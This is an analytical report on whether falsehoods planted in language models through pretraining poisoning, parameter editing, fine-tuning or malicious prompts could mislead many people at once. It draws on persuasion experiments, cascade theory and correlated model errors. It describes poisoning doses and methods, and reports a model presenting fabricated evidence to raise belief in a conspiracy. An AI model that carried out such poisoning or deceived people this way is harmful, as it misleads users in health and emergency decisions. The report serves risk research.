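A falsehood that appears in ordinary answers fits the warning better than a backdoor does, because it can reach everyone who asks about the topic. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted such falsehoods in models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained the models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent, or 100 million, were for the attack. The planted text consisted of conversations in which an assistant always preferred one of two products or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison.

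The researchers then put the models through post-training on clean data, first with example answers and then with human preferences. The planted claims still had a measurable effect. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, one model answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave areas of 121,500 and 126,500 square miles. The real figures are about 269,000 and 164,000. The false figures might well make the answer more believable to a user who didn't know the real ones.

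An attack of this size requires a lot of poisoned text. This one used almost 240 times as many poisoned tokens as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, and poisoning 0.1 percent of a one-trillion-token collection would take a billion tokens.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on planted preferences, such as for Pfizer's vaccine over Moderna's, but post-training removed most of the effect. At the 0.1 percent dose, their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, favoured the planted choice in 71.5 percent of tests, up from 52.5 percent. After training on clean example conversations, it did so in 54.0 percent, compared with 51.3 percent for an unpoisoned model. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the original shift, while the two largest kept less than 15 percent.

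These results are hard to reconcile fully with those of Zhang and colleagues, who found that attacks persisted in larger models. The results differ partly because Zhang and colleagues called an attack persistent if it had any measurable effect after post-training. The two groups also used different post-training data. Graf and colleagues' trend is mildly reassuring, but a model with 1.3 billion parameters is too small to establish what would happen in a leading commercial model.

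Their figures also suggest, though only roughly, that more clean data does little to protect a model from planted claims. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a 65-million-parameter model at a dose of 0.01 percent trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, and a 709-million-parameter model at 0.001 percent trained on about 280,000. The larger model trained on eleven times as much text in total, yet before post-training its planted preference had shifted by 11.1 percentage points, compared with 9.5 in the smaller model. The extra clean text may not have helped much because so little of it compared the same two brands.

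### Attackers who can reach the model itself

Some attackers could plant a falsehood by editing a model's parameters directly, without influencing pretraining. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) did this in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*. By changing about 1.1 percent of a model's parameters, they could make it give false medical information, and they tested this on 1,025 false statements. One edited model described nitroprusside, a drug for high blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar. The falsehoods also appeared when the researchers reworded the questions, and the models' general language performance didn't change.

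An attacker would need a copy of the model and a way to pass off the edited version as genuine. That is unrealistic for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but more plausible for open models. Han and colleagues describe research groups downloading open models from a shared repository, adapting them and uploading the results for others to use. A falsehood inserted early in that process could reach many medical chatbots, though it wouldn't reach people who use other models.

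In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller collection of data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on patient notes paired with either sound or harmful advice. The version trained on sound advice recommended vaccination in 99.5 percent of cases, while the version poisoned with harmful advice did so in 20.4 percent. The poisoned version recommended dangerous drug combinations in 60.2 percent of cases, compared with 0.5 percent for the clean one. On three standard medical benchmarks, the poisoned versions scored at most 6.5 percentage points lower than the clean ones, and some scored slightly higher.

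The attack needed a large share of poisoned examples, and an attacker with that much control may not need to train the model. When Yang and colleagues added malicious instructions to the prompt, GPT-4o's rate of vaccine recommendations fell from 88.1 to 6.5 percent. If a hospital's chatbot began to discourage vaccination, investigators would have to check its instructions as well as its training.

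Larger models don't appear to resist fine-tuning attacks better than smaller ones. *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) compared 23 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones picked up planted behaviour faster. In Yang and colleagues' tests, newer models were no more robust than older ones.

### How firmly a planted fact takes hold

A model can repeat a planted falsehood without connecting it to anything else it has learned. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and Dumas, 2025) therefore tested whether the falsehood influenced answers to questions several logical steps away, whether the model kept to it when challenged or asked to examine its own answer, and whether the model's internal activity for the falsehood resembled its activity for genuine knowledge.

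Training on many documents consistent with the false fact often worked on these tests, but editing parameters directly did badly, as did stating the false fact in the prompt. The poor results for editing cast doubt on Han and colleagues' conclusion that their edited facts had become thoroughly integrated into the model's knowledge. They also fit Ye and colleagues' finding that an edited fact often fails to carry over into longer inferences.

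A shallow falsehood is enough to cause some kinds of harm. A parent may ask a model for the maximum dose of a painkiller and act on its first answer. Deeper integration of the falsehood would matter more if the parent asked, "Are you sure?" or had a long conversation with the model.

Slocum and colleagues found that even the document method was unreliable for planting falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge about the world. The model abandoned those falsehoods more easily, and their internal traces differed from those of genuine knowledge. An attacker would therefore probably have more success with a claim that fits what the model has otherwise learned, such as that one brand of tablet has been withdrawn, than with a claim that water is poisonous. People are also more likely to believe the claim about the tablets.

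Attackers may get further chances when developers keep updating a model. *Layer of Truth* (2025) examines whether repeated misinformation during continued pretraining on new text can overwrite facts a model has already learned. It compares this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a statement more believable after hearing it several times.

The table compares the experiments by what the attacker would need and how well the planted behaviour lasted.

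| Study | What they planted | Attacker's access | Model size (parameters) | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish or German after a trigger | Some training documents | 600 million to 13 billion | Clean training weakened the German backdoor, and targeted training nearly removed it |
| Alber and colleagues | False medical claims | Some training documents | 1.3 and 4 billion | Further medical training gave no significant improvement |
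| Zhang and colleagues | False comparisons and product preferences | 0.1% of pretraining data | 600 million to 7 billion | Measurable after post-training |
| Graf and colleagues | Brand preferences | 0.001% to 0.1% of pretraining data | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Mostly gone after post-training in the larger models |
| Yang and colleagues | Harmful medical advice | Control of fine-tuning data | 7 to 70 billion, plus GPT-4 and GPT-4o | Adjusting the parameters helped on some tasks |
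| Han and colleagues | False medical facts | Direct access to the parameters | 8 billion and others | Survived rewording of the question |

### The Pravda network and data voids

Outside the laboratory, the most frequently cited attempt is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. In audits by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, chatbots repeated the network's false claims, possibly because it had poisoned their training data. A reply in the *Harvard Misinformation Review* argued that most of the repetitions are instead explained by data voids (topics with few reliable sources) and retrieval (chatbots searching the web as they answer).

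The two findings are compatible, because this kind of audit measures what a chatbot tells its users, and the dispute is about why it says it. Suppose a website invents a scandal involving a small-town mayor. No reliable newspaper covers it, because it never happened, and few bother to deny it. A chatbot that searches the web for the mayor's name and the alleged crime will find mostly the invented story, and can repeat it even if its training data contain nothing about the mayor.

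An audit can partly separate the two explanations. If the chatbot repeats the claim with web search switched off, the claim may have come from training, although the model could also be agreeing with a leading question. If it repeats the claim only with search on, the claim more likely came from the search results. A story invented after the developer stopped collecting training data can't have come from that data. Without such tests, a count of false answers is poor evidence that anyone has poisoned a model, though it is good evidence that users are receiving propaganda.

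A page published in the morning can appear in a chatbot's search results that afternoon, whereas poisoned pretraining data has to be in place before the developer collects the data, usually months before users see the model. Retrieval is therefore the more practical route for an attacker who wants to exploit a sudden crisis, but it is a different danger from the one in the warning about training data.

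Data voids can also make training data easier to poison. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker could more easily saturate the available text in a language with few web pages. The same should hold for an obscure subject in English. The harm is usually limited because few people ask about obscure subjects. But if a tank of a little-known industrial chemical leaks near a city, a great many people may ask the same few models the same question about it.

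## Do people believe false AI statements and act on them?

Suppose thousands of residents ask a chatbot about the leaking tank and get the same false answer. Some may find it credible and do nothing. Others may change their minds about the danger, tell a neighbour they plan to leave, or actually leave. Researchers often measure one of these outcomes and draw conclusions about another. For instance, a survey that asks bank customers whether a rumour would make them withdraw their savings measures stated intention, which people can express without effort or risk.

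In persuasion experiments, researchers instruct a model to argue for a position and measure how much people's views change. In reliance experiments, people work on a task with AI advice that is sometimes wrong, and researchers measure how much the wrong advice misleads them. Reliance experiments are closer to the scenario in this report, because a chatbot that repeats an error from its training data usually isn't arguing for anything, but the persuasion experiments are much larger.

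### Finding a falsehood credible

People seem to be bad at noticing a persuader's false claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, an AI system or a human tried to persuade the person. Software checked the persuaders' factual claims. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). People's sense of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

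In some conditions, people preferred the false side. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy at 4.11 out of 5 and the arguments against it at 3.84. They also reported hearing more new information from the model that argued for it. Costello and colleagues suggest that surprising claims may feel more informative. They also note that participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so arguing against the theory challenged their judgement.

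### Changing an opinion

The 1,092 people in that first experiment rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Arguing for the conspiracy raised belief by 13.6 points on average, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points, but the difference between these effects could be due to chance. Large changes were more often away from a conspiracy, with 16 percent of people moving at least 40 points away from one and only 7 percent moving that far towards one. A second experiment with ordinary GPT-4o gave similar averages.

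One participant was 49 percent confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o presented fabricated evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99 percent. A second conversation rebutting the false claims lowered it to 10 percent. Such corrections generally worked well, leaving average belief below where it had started. But they reached every misled participant within minutes and addressed the exact claims each person had heard, which a public correction can't do.

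When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, the rise in belief shrank to 4.6 points. That instruction helps only if the model can tell true from false, so it would do little about a falsehood the model had learned as fact.

In the largest persuasion study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 ordinary political issues. Models told to supply facts and evidence were more persuasive than those told to use storytelling or moral appeals. They moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

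The settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When told to supply facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. With the most persuasive combination of settings, nearly 30 percent of claims were inaccurate.

In the study, the number of claims a model makes, rather than lying, appears to be what persuades people, though errors increase with the number of claims. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. The later contest between AI systems and humans supports this. Models persuaded people more than elite debaters did, by 4.6 points, while writing 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it only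 tied with debaters who had trained against it.

These effects fade. In the *Science* study, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversation, the AI effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is good news for elections, but it matters less for an event that would be over within days.

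### Intending to act, and acting

Costello and colleagues came closest to measuring intention when they asked participants to write mock social media posts. The chatbot had a large effect on the posts when it argued against a conspiracy theory, but little effect when it argued for one. People may privately find a strange claim more credible without being willing to endorse it publicly. If so, a falsehood from a chatbot would spread less by word of mouth than one would expect from the belief scores.

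*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured actual behaviour by having models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address and agree to receive updates. About seven minutes of persuasion raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

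Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to raise support for a petition, but the weakest of eight strategies for getting people to sign it. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a condition's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour, though they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Opinions moved mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while signing rose mostly among people who already had. If that pattern holds in an emergency, a false answer about the tank would prompt action mostly among residents who already distrusted the factory.

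The donation experiment is part of the 2026 contest with human experts. Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers talked to people for about ten minutes, and each person could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, when people received a new £1 bonus, neither effect was detectable.

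Neither experiment on behaviour was designed to test falsehoods. The researchers told the models to win support for real causes, and the donation prompt asked for concrete facts about what a gift achieves. The experiments with deliberate falsehoods measured beliefs and mock posts. Since people are poor at telling true claims from false ones, it's reasonable to suspect that a false claim would prompt action about as well as a true one, but these studies don't show this.

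### A long conversation and a passing answer

Most of these effects come from conversations rather than single replies. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, point out that a long exchange can shift someone's views in steps too small to notice, and that a model can adjust to each response in real time. If a resident objects that the air smells fine, for example, the model can reply that some gases are odourless.

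In the *Science* study, some people read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation with the AI. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 points (41 percent) with GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52 percent) with GPT-4.5. Those figures imply that the message alone moved opinion by about 7 points, so most of the effect didn't require a conversation.

A false answer given in passing differs from a short persuasive message. Someone who asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller usually has no opinion to defend, so a single wrong number is enough to mislead them. Persuasion experiments on contested political issues may therefore understate how easily people accept a plain factual error. They may also overstate the danger where people have strong views of their own.

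### Following wrong advice

Research on automation bias predates chatbots. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of work in aviation, medicine and the military. The review attributed over-reliance on automation to how people direct their limited attention, since they check a machine less when they have other things to watch.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people accept a chatbot's false answers in three experiments with 1,372 participants. The questions were adapted from a test in which an obvious answer is often wrong. A well-known question of this type is how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts if five machines make five parts in five minutes. (The answer is five minutes.) Participants could consult the chatbot or ignore it, and hidden instructions determined whether it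 gave a right or wrong answer.

People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. Compared with having no chatbot, their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when it was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors. If the gain and loss in accuracy stayed the same however reliable the chatbot was, people would benefit on average from one that was right only 38 percent of the time. So relying on a chatbot helps people in daily life, and they get little practice in spotting an answer that could hurt them.

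False AI statements can also mislead professionals. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent over 736 decisions. In 48 cases the physician's first answer was right and the system's was wrong, and in 17 of those the physician gave up the right answer.

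When physicians judged that none of the cited sources supported the system's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one source did. Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign supportive citations, and physicians who already found the answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. The number of cases was also small, and the questions came from medical benchmarks, not patients in a clinic.

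The system used retrieval, so this isn't a direct test of errors from training data. But it suggests another reason to worry more about widespread myths than about guesses, since an AI can cite several real sources for a myth that many websites repeat.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports less reliance on AI in a randomised trial where pathologists reviewed cases with and without AI assistance. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error, or about one for every ten wrong predictions. The rate at which pathologists yielded to the AI is higher if some of them would have been wrong anyway. Pathologists can also check the AI's answer against the specimen, while a local resident who asks about a chemical has no comparable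 evidence.

### What makes people more careful

The evidence is mixed on whether chatbots persuade people by sounding confident. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which emphatic wording helped explain a model's advantage over human persuaders. In their own study, the models used fewer emphatic words than the humans, and fewer hedges such as "perhaps". Adjusting for these differences didn't reduce the models' advantage. This was a statistical adjustment, not an experiment that varied the wording of a wrong answer, so it doesn't show how much hedging would protect people.

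Explaining an AI's output doesn't reliably protect people from being misled by it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Adding a visual explanation didn't eliminate the effect.

Labeling messages as AI-generated doesn't seem to help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels didn't make messages less persuasive. These labels only show where a message came from. A warning that a particular answer may be wrong could work better, but someone would have to know which answers to flag.

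General warnings about AI errors may add little to what people already know. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, using scenarios about an imaginary chatbot. Participants were widely aware that such systems hallucinate, but often unaware of problems in how developers collect and use data. Someone who knows that chatbots sometimes make things up could ask again or try another chatbot, but that is little help if the chatbots share the same error.

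Time pressure is the condition most relevant to a crisis. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a chatbot that was right made up for some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, while one that was wrong still reduced accuracy. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and told them after each question whether they had been right. This may have made people somewhat more careful, but wrong advice still reduced their accuracy. People in an emergency, such as those deciding whether to flee a gas cloud, usually don't get that kind of feedback before they have to act.

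### The case that the fears are overblown

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that AI falsehoods will cause much harm. There is already more misinformation than anyone could read, and people who want a false story can find one, so making such stories easier to produce changes little unless demand also rises. People also discount what they hear from sources they don't trust. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) suggests that AI persuasion could also have little effect if models are no better than the best human persuaders, or if content from opposing sides cancels out.

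Newer experiments have weakened part of the sceptics' case. Models were more persuasive than skilled humans in text conversations, and participants rarely noticed which claims were false. But Hackenburg and colleagues agree with the sceptics that reach is the main obstacle. Their political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and they paid people to take part. Few people would spend that long talking to a propaganda bot unpaid. They also note that the number of people who see a message tends to vary far more than its persuasiveness, so a less persuasive message can have more effect if many more people see it.

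That objection works well against propaganda but less well against the warning about training data. People bring their own questions to a chatbot, so its false answers don't have to find an audience as propaganda does. Hackenburg and colleagues report that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and that social media users call on them in public political arguments. The point about demand is also weaker here, because the resident who asks about the leak wants a correct answer, not a false story, and has chosen a source that is usually right. Rival propaganda campaigns may cancel each other out, but an accidental error in the training data has no organized opposition.

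The sceptics have a stronger argument about the size of the actions studied. Signing a petition takes a few minutes, and the donation experiment involved only £1. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to decisions with higher stakes. Someone who gives an extra 21 pence after talking to a model might still want a second opinion before abandoning a house or stopping a heart medicine. That second opinion would offer less protection if it came from someone who had asked the same chatbot.

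## Why might many people and systems act on the same falsehood at once?

A second opinion is useful only if it's independent of the first. People deciding whether to flee a chemical leak can lose that independence in two ways. They may copy one another, so that a hundred people leave because of the guesses of two or three, or they may all have consulted the same chatbot. The theory of copying is decades older than language models, while the evidence on shared AI sources is patchier and mostly dates from 2025 and 2026.

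### How sensible people copy a mistake

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that copying other people can be rational. In their model, people choose one after another between two options, such as leaving and staying. Each person has a private signal, which is evidence that nobody else sees, such as a smell in the garden or a call to a friend at the factory. Each person also sees what everyone before them chose, but not why.

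Suppose the leak is harmless, each signal is right 70 percent of the time, and danger and safety seemed equally likely beforehand. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin to decide.

1. The first resident has only a private signal and follows it.
2. The second resident can infer the first one's signal from that choice. If the second resident's own signal agrees, they do the same. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and the coin decides.
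3. If the first two residents chose differently, the third starts afresh. If both left, the third leaves too, even with a signal that points to safety.

The third resident leaves even with a safety signal. That signal cancels the first departure, which must have come from a danger signal. The second departure probably came from a danger signal too, although it might have been a coin toss, so the chance of danger is 57 percent, just enough to make leaving the better bet. The fourth resident knows that the third would have left either way, so learns nothing from that departure and faces the same calculation, as does everyone after. This is an information cascade, and the later departures add no evidence.

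With these numbers, the first two residents both stay with probability 0.595 and both leave with probability 0.195. Otherwise they split and the process starts again. The chance that a cascade is the wrong one is therefore 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or 24.7 percent. For signals that are right with probability p, the general formula is:

P(wrong cascade) = (1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

A resident who ignored the neighbours would be wrong 30 percent of the time, and a crowd of a thousand does only slightly better, even though a majority vote on its thousand private signals would almost never be wrong. Cascades also start early, with only about a 1 in 2,400 chance that ten people decide without starting one.

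Bikhchandani and colleagues also show that if the best-informed person chooses first, the second person defers immediately and everyone else follows. They had parents, teachers and community leaders in mind. A neighbour who is known to have consulted a usually reliable chatbot could have the same influence, and one false answer could then lead people who never asked the chatbot to act on it.

The model assumes that residents reason perfectly, see every earlier choice and never talk. Real neighbours can ask each other why they're leaving, and a cascade becomes much weaker once somebody admits to having decided by coin toss. The model also measures a cascade by the number of people who have chosen, not by the time that passes. In one of the economists' own examples, the share of growers planting a hybrid corn in a New Mexico village rose from zero to 60 percent in two years, then fell to 3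 percent over the next two, after the villagers decided that it tasted worse. A chemical leak would leave much less time to reconsider.

### Why a cascade can break

A cascade of a million people may rest on the evidence of the first two, so very little new information can break it. Suppose the fire service announces that the leak is harmless, and residents trust the announcement only as much as one neighbour's hunch. A resident whose own signal also points to safety now puts the chance of danger at 36 percent instead of 57, and stays. Residents with danger signals still leave, so choices again depend on private evidence and later residents can learn from them.

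Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much public information helps when signals are right 75 percent of the time. Without it, the crowd ends up in the correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one public release per 1,000 people raises that to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98. The calculations treat each release as new, independent evidence, so ten news sites quoting the same press officer would not count as ten releases.

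A correction changes what people do next, but it can't undo what others have already done. When the action is irreversible, the number of people who take it before the first correction is released matters most.

In the model, a vague public statement made before anyone has chosen can also leave some people worse off, because it makes the first choices less informative to those who follow. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore doubt that health authorities should always rush to release sketchy findings, and they mention the oat bran fad that followed early reports about cholesterol. Once a cascade has begun, however, further public information helps everyone who has yet to choose.

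### A small difference in the crowd

People also follow others for reasons unrelated to evidence. For example, a rioter is less likely to be arrested in a large riot than in a small one. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) modeled each person as having a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will.

If ten households on a street have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, they will all leave. The household with threshold 0 leaves on its own, which prompts the one with threshold 1, and those two departures prompt the one with threshold 2, until the street is empty. If the household with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first household would leave, because no other household would act on a single departure. Granovetter made the same point with two almost identical crowds of 100 people in a square, one of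 which ends with 100 rioters and the other with one.

A shared falsehood can close such a gap. If a chatbot convinces one of the households with threshold 2 to leave regardless of the neighbours, two households leave at the start and the other eight follow. Because persuading one more household can empty the street, mass action is hard to predict from average opinion, and a crowd's calm response to one false alarm is weak evidence of how it will respond to the next.

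Granovetter applied the same idea to rumours, since some people repeat a story only after hearing it from several others. If three friends got the story from the same chatbot, such a person would still count them as three confirmations.

Corrections may also work less well in a bank run than in an information cascade. People who copied their neighbours because the neighbours seemed to know something can change their minds after a credible denial. But a bank customer who disbelieves a rumour may still withdraw their money, because other people's withdrawals could drain the bank.

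### One source for a thousand people

People who share a source can make the same mistake without seeing one another. The table compares three hypothetical crowds. In the first, 1,000 people each consult a different, independent source that is wrong 5 percent of the time. In the second, 1,000 people all consult one model that gives everyone the same wrong answer on 5 percent of questions. In the third, people have independent sources but choose in turn and copy, as in the cascade model.

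| How 1,000 people decide | Average number wrong | Usual outcome | Chance that most are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sources, no copying | 50 | 30 to 70 wrong | Practically zero |
| Independent sources, with copying | About 28 | Almost nobody or almost everybody wrong | 2.8% |
| One shared model | 50 | Nobody or everybody wrong | 5% |

If each mistake does its own small harm, independent sources and a shared model are equally harmful on average. The shared model is much worse if the harm occurs only when many people make the same mistake at once, as when cars block the only road out of town. Independent sources reduce that risk, but much of this protection is lost if people copy one another instead of acting on information from their own source.

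Mass mistakes could be rarer if people relied on an accurate chatbot instead of copying one another. When each person's hunch is right 70 percent of the time, copying misleads the crowd in about a quarter of cases. If everyone switched to a chatbot that was right 95 percent of the time, that would fall to one case in twenty. But the mistakes could happen faster, because nobody would have to wait to see what others did.

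They might also be harder to correct. The third resident in the cascade was only 57 percent sure of the danger. Someone who had no view beforehand and trusts a chatbot to be right 95 percent of the time will be 95 percent sure once it warns them. If an announcement they consider 70 percent reliable then denies the danger, they will still be 89 percent sure. Their confidence would fall to 50 percent or below only if they trusted the announcement at least as much as the chatbot.

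All this assumes that the model gives everyone the same wrong answer, which is more likely when it repeats a widespread myth than when it guesses at a fact missing from its training data.

### How many people ask

Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, as Hackenburg and colleagues noted. A survey by Hartley and colleagues, cited in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), found that the share of US workers who had adopted language models rose from 30 percent at the end of 2024 to 45 percent by mid-2025. That survey is more than a year old, so the share may well be higher now.

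These figures put only a loose ceiling on the number of people a falsehood could reach. The actual number depends on how many people ask one model about the same subject before a correction arrives. If a chatbot had 300 million weekly users and one in 10,000 of them asked about a particular drug during a scare, 30,000 people would ask. Their questions would differ in wording and detail, so they might not all get the same answer. If many did get the same wrong answer, it could take longer for anyone to notice than if the error were on a newspaper's front page, where competitors and the drug company would see it, because a chatbot's answers are private.

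### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Not everyone uses the same model. If different models made unrelated errors, a crowd split among five of them would be much safer than a crowd that relied on one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' errors are related, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One, from the company Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. For every pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

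On Helm, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for random picks among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had nine wrong options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random picks. Models from the same company agreed more often. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

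More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after the researchers adjusted for shared companies and, where they had the data, for shared architecture and similar size. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining ones are the same across models. Competition between companies may therefore not keep errors independent.

Some of the agreement could have innocent explanations. People who write multiple-choice questions try to make one wrong option tempting, so human candidates would tend to choose it too, and Kim and colleagues had no human comparison for these questions. If some answer keys are mistaken, good models will also agree on correct answers that are marked wrong. Both points weaken the inference that shared training data caused the agreement, though a shared error could still harm the people who receive it.

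The 60 percent is also a share of the cases in which both models failed, so it doesn't measure how often two models fail together, which matters too. Suppose that two models are each wrong on 5 percent of questions with three wrong options. If their errors were unrelated, they would give the same false answer to about 1 question in 1,200. If the second model instead missed half of the questions that the first one missed (an invented figure), and they agreed on 60 percent of those, they would give the same false answer to about 1 question in 67.

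*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a more recent test of 15 models, found even stronger agreement. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If errors were independent, 15 reasonably good models would usually outvote the few that were wrong. The gap therefore suggests shared errors, although weak models could also have lowered the vote's accuracy.

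More hopefully, at least one of the 15 models in the same test was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so any wrong answer to those questions conflicted with another model's answer. A user who asked several models and saw them disagree would know to be careful but wouldn't know which one to believe, and most people in a hurry ask only one.

### Similar answers to open questions

Different models also give similar responses to requests that have no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as to write a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They scored how similar two responses were in meaning, using software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79 percent of cases, one model's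 responses to a single request averaged more than 0.8. Averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese Qwen family wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that responses to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor and a recipe do, even if the ideas differ. The researchers therefore scored pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, and 20 to 32 percent of those pairs also passed a similarity of 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed it two or three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish the "hivemind", but they don't claim to have refuted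 it.

On this evidence, the objection to the measure is sound, but the models are still fairly similar. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test of 15 newer models, 80.5 percent of 750 metaphors about time involved a river. That metaphor is harmless even if many people read it. The multiple-choice tests are more relevant to the warning because they measure falsehoods.

### When software makes the decision

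Companies increasingly use AI agents, models that take actions such as placing orders or trading shares, often without a person approving each one. These agents could act on the same falsehood at once for the same reasons people do.

Kim and colleagues simulated employers using language models to screen applicants, with real résumés and job descriptions. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants presumably deserved to be rejected by all 20 employers, but the result shows how much separate employers' decisions can converge when they delegate them to different models.

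The best-known experiment on copying among models is more reassuring. Hansen and Lee, economists in the US Federal Reserve System, repeated a 2009 trading experiment with four language models in place of 32 finance professionals. Traders decided in turn whether to buy or sell an asset that would turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each saw the earlier trades and a private signal that was right 70 percent of the time. In the basic version, the price already reflected what earlier trades had revealed, so traders did best by following their own signals.

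The professionals followed their own signal in 46 percent of decisions, and the models in 61 percent. The professionals traded in one direction regardless of their signal in 19 percent of decisions, compared with 9 percent for the models. When the models ignored their signal in this way, they always traded against the crowd. In another version, where following the crowd was sometimes more profitable, the models followed their signal 97 percent of the time and still never ignored it to follow the crowd.

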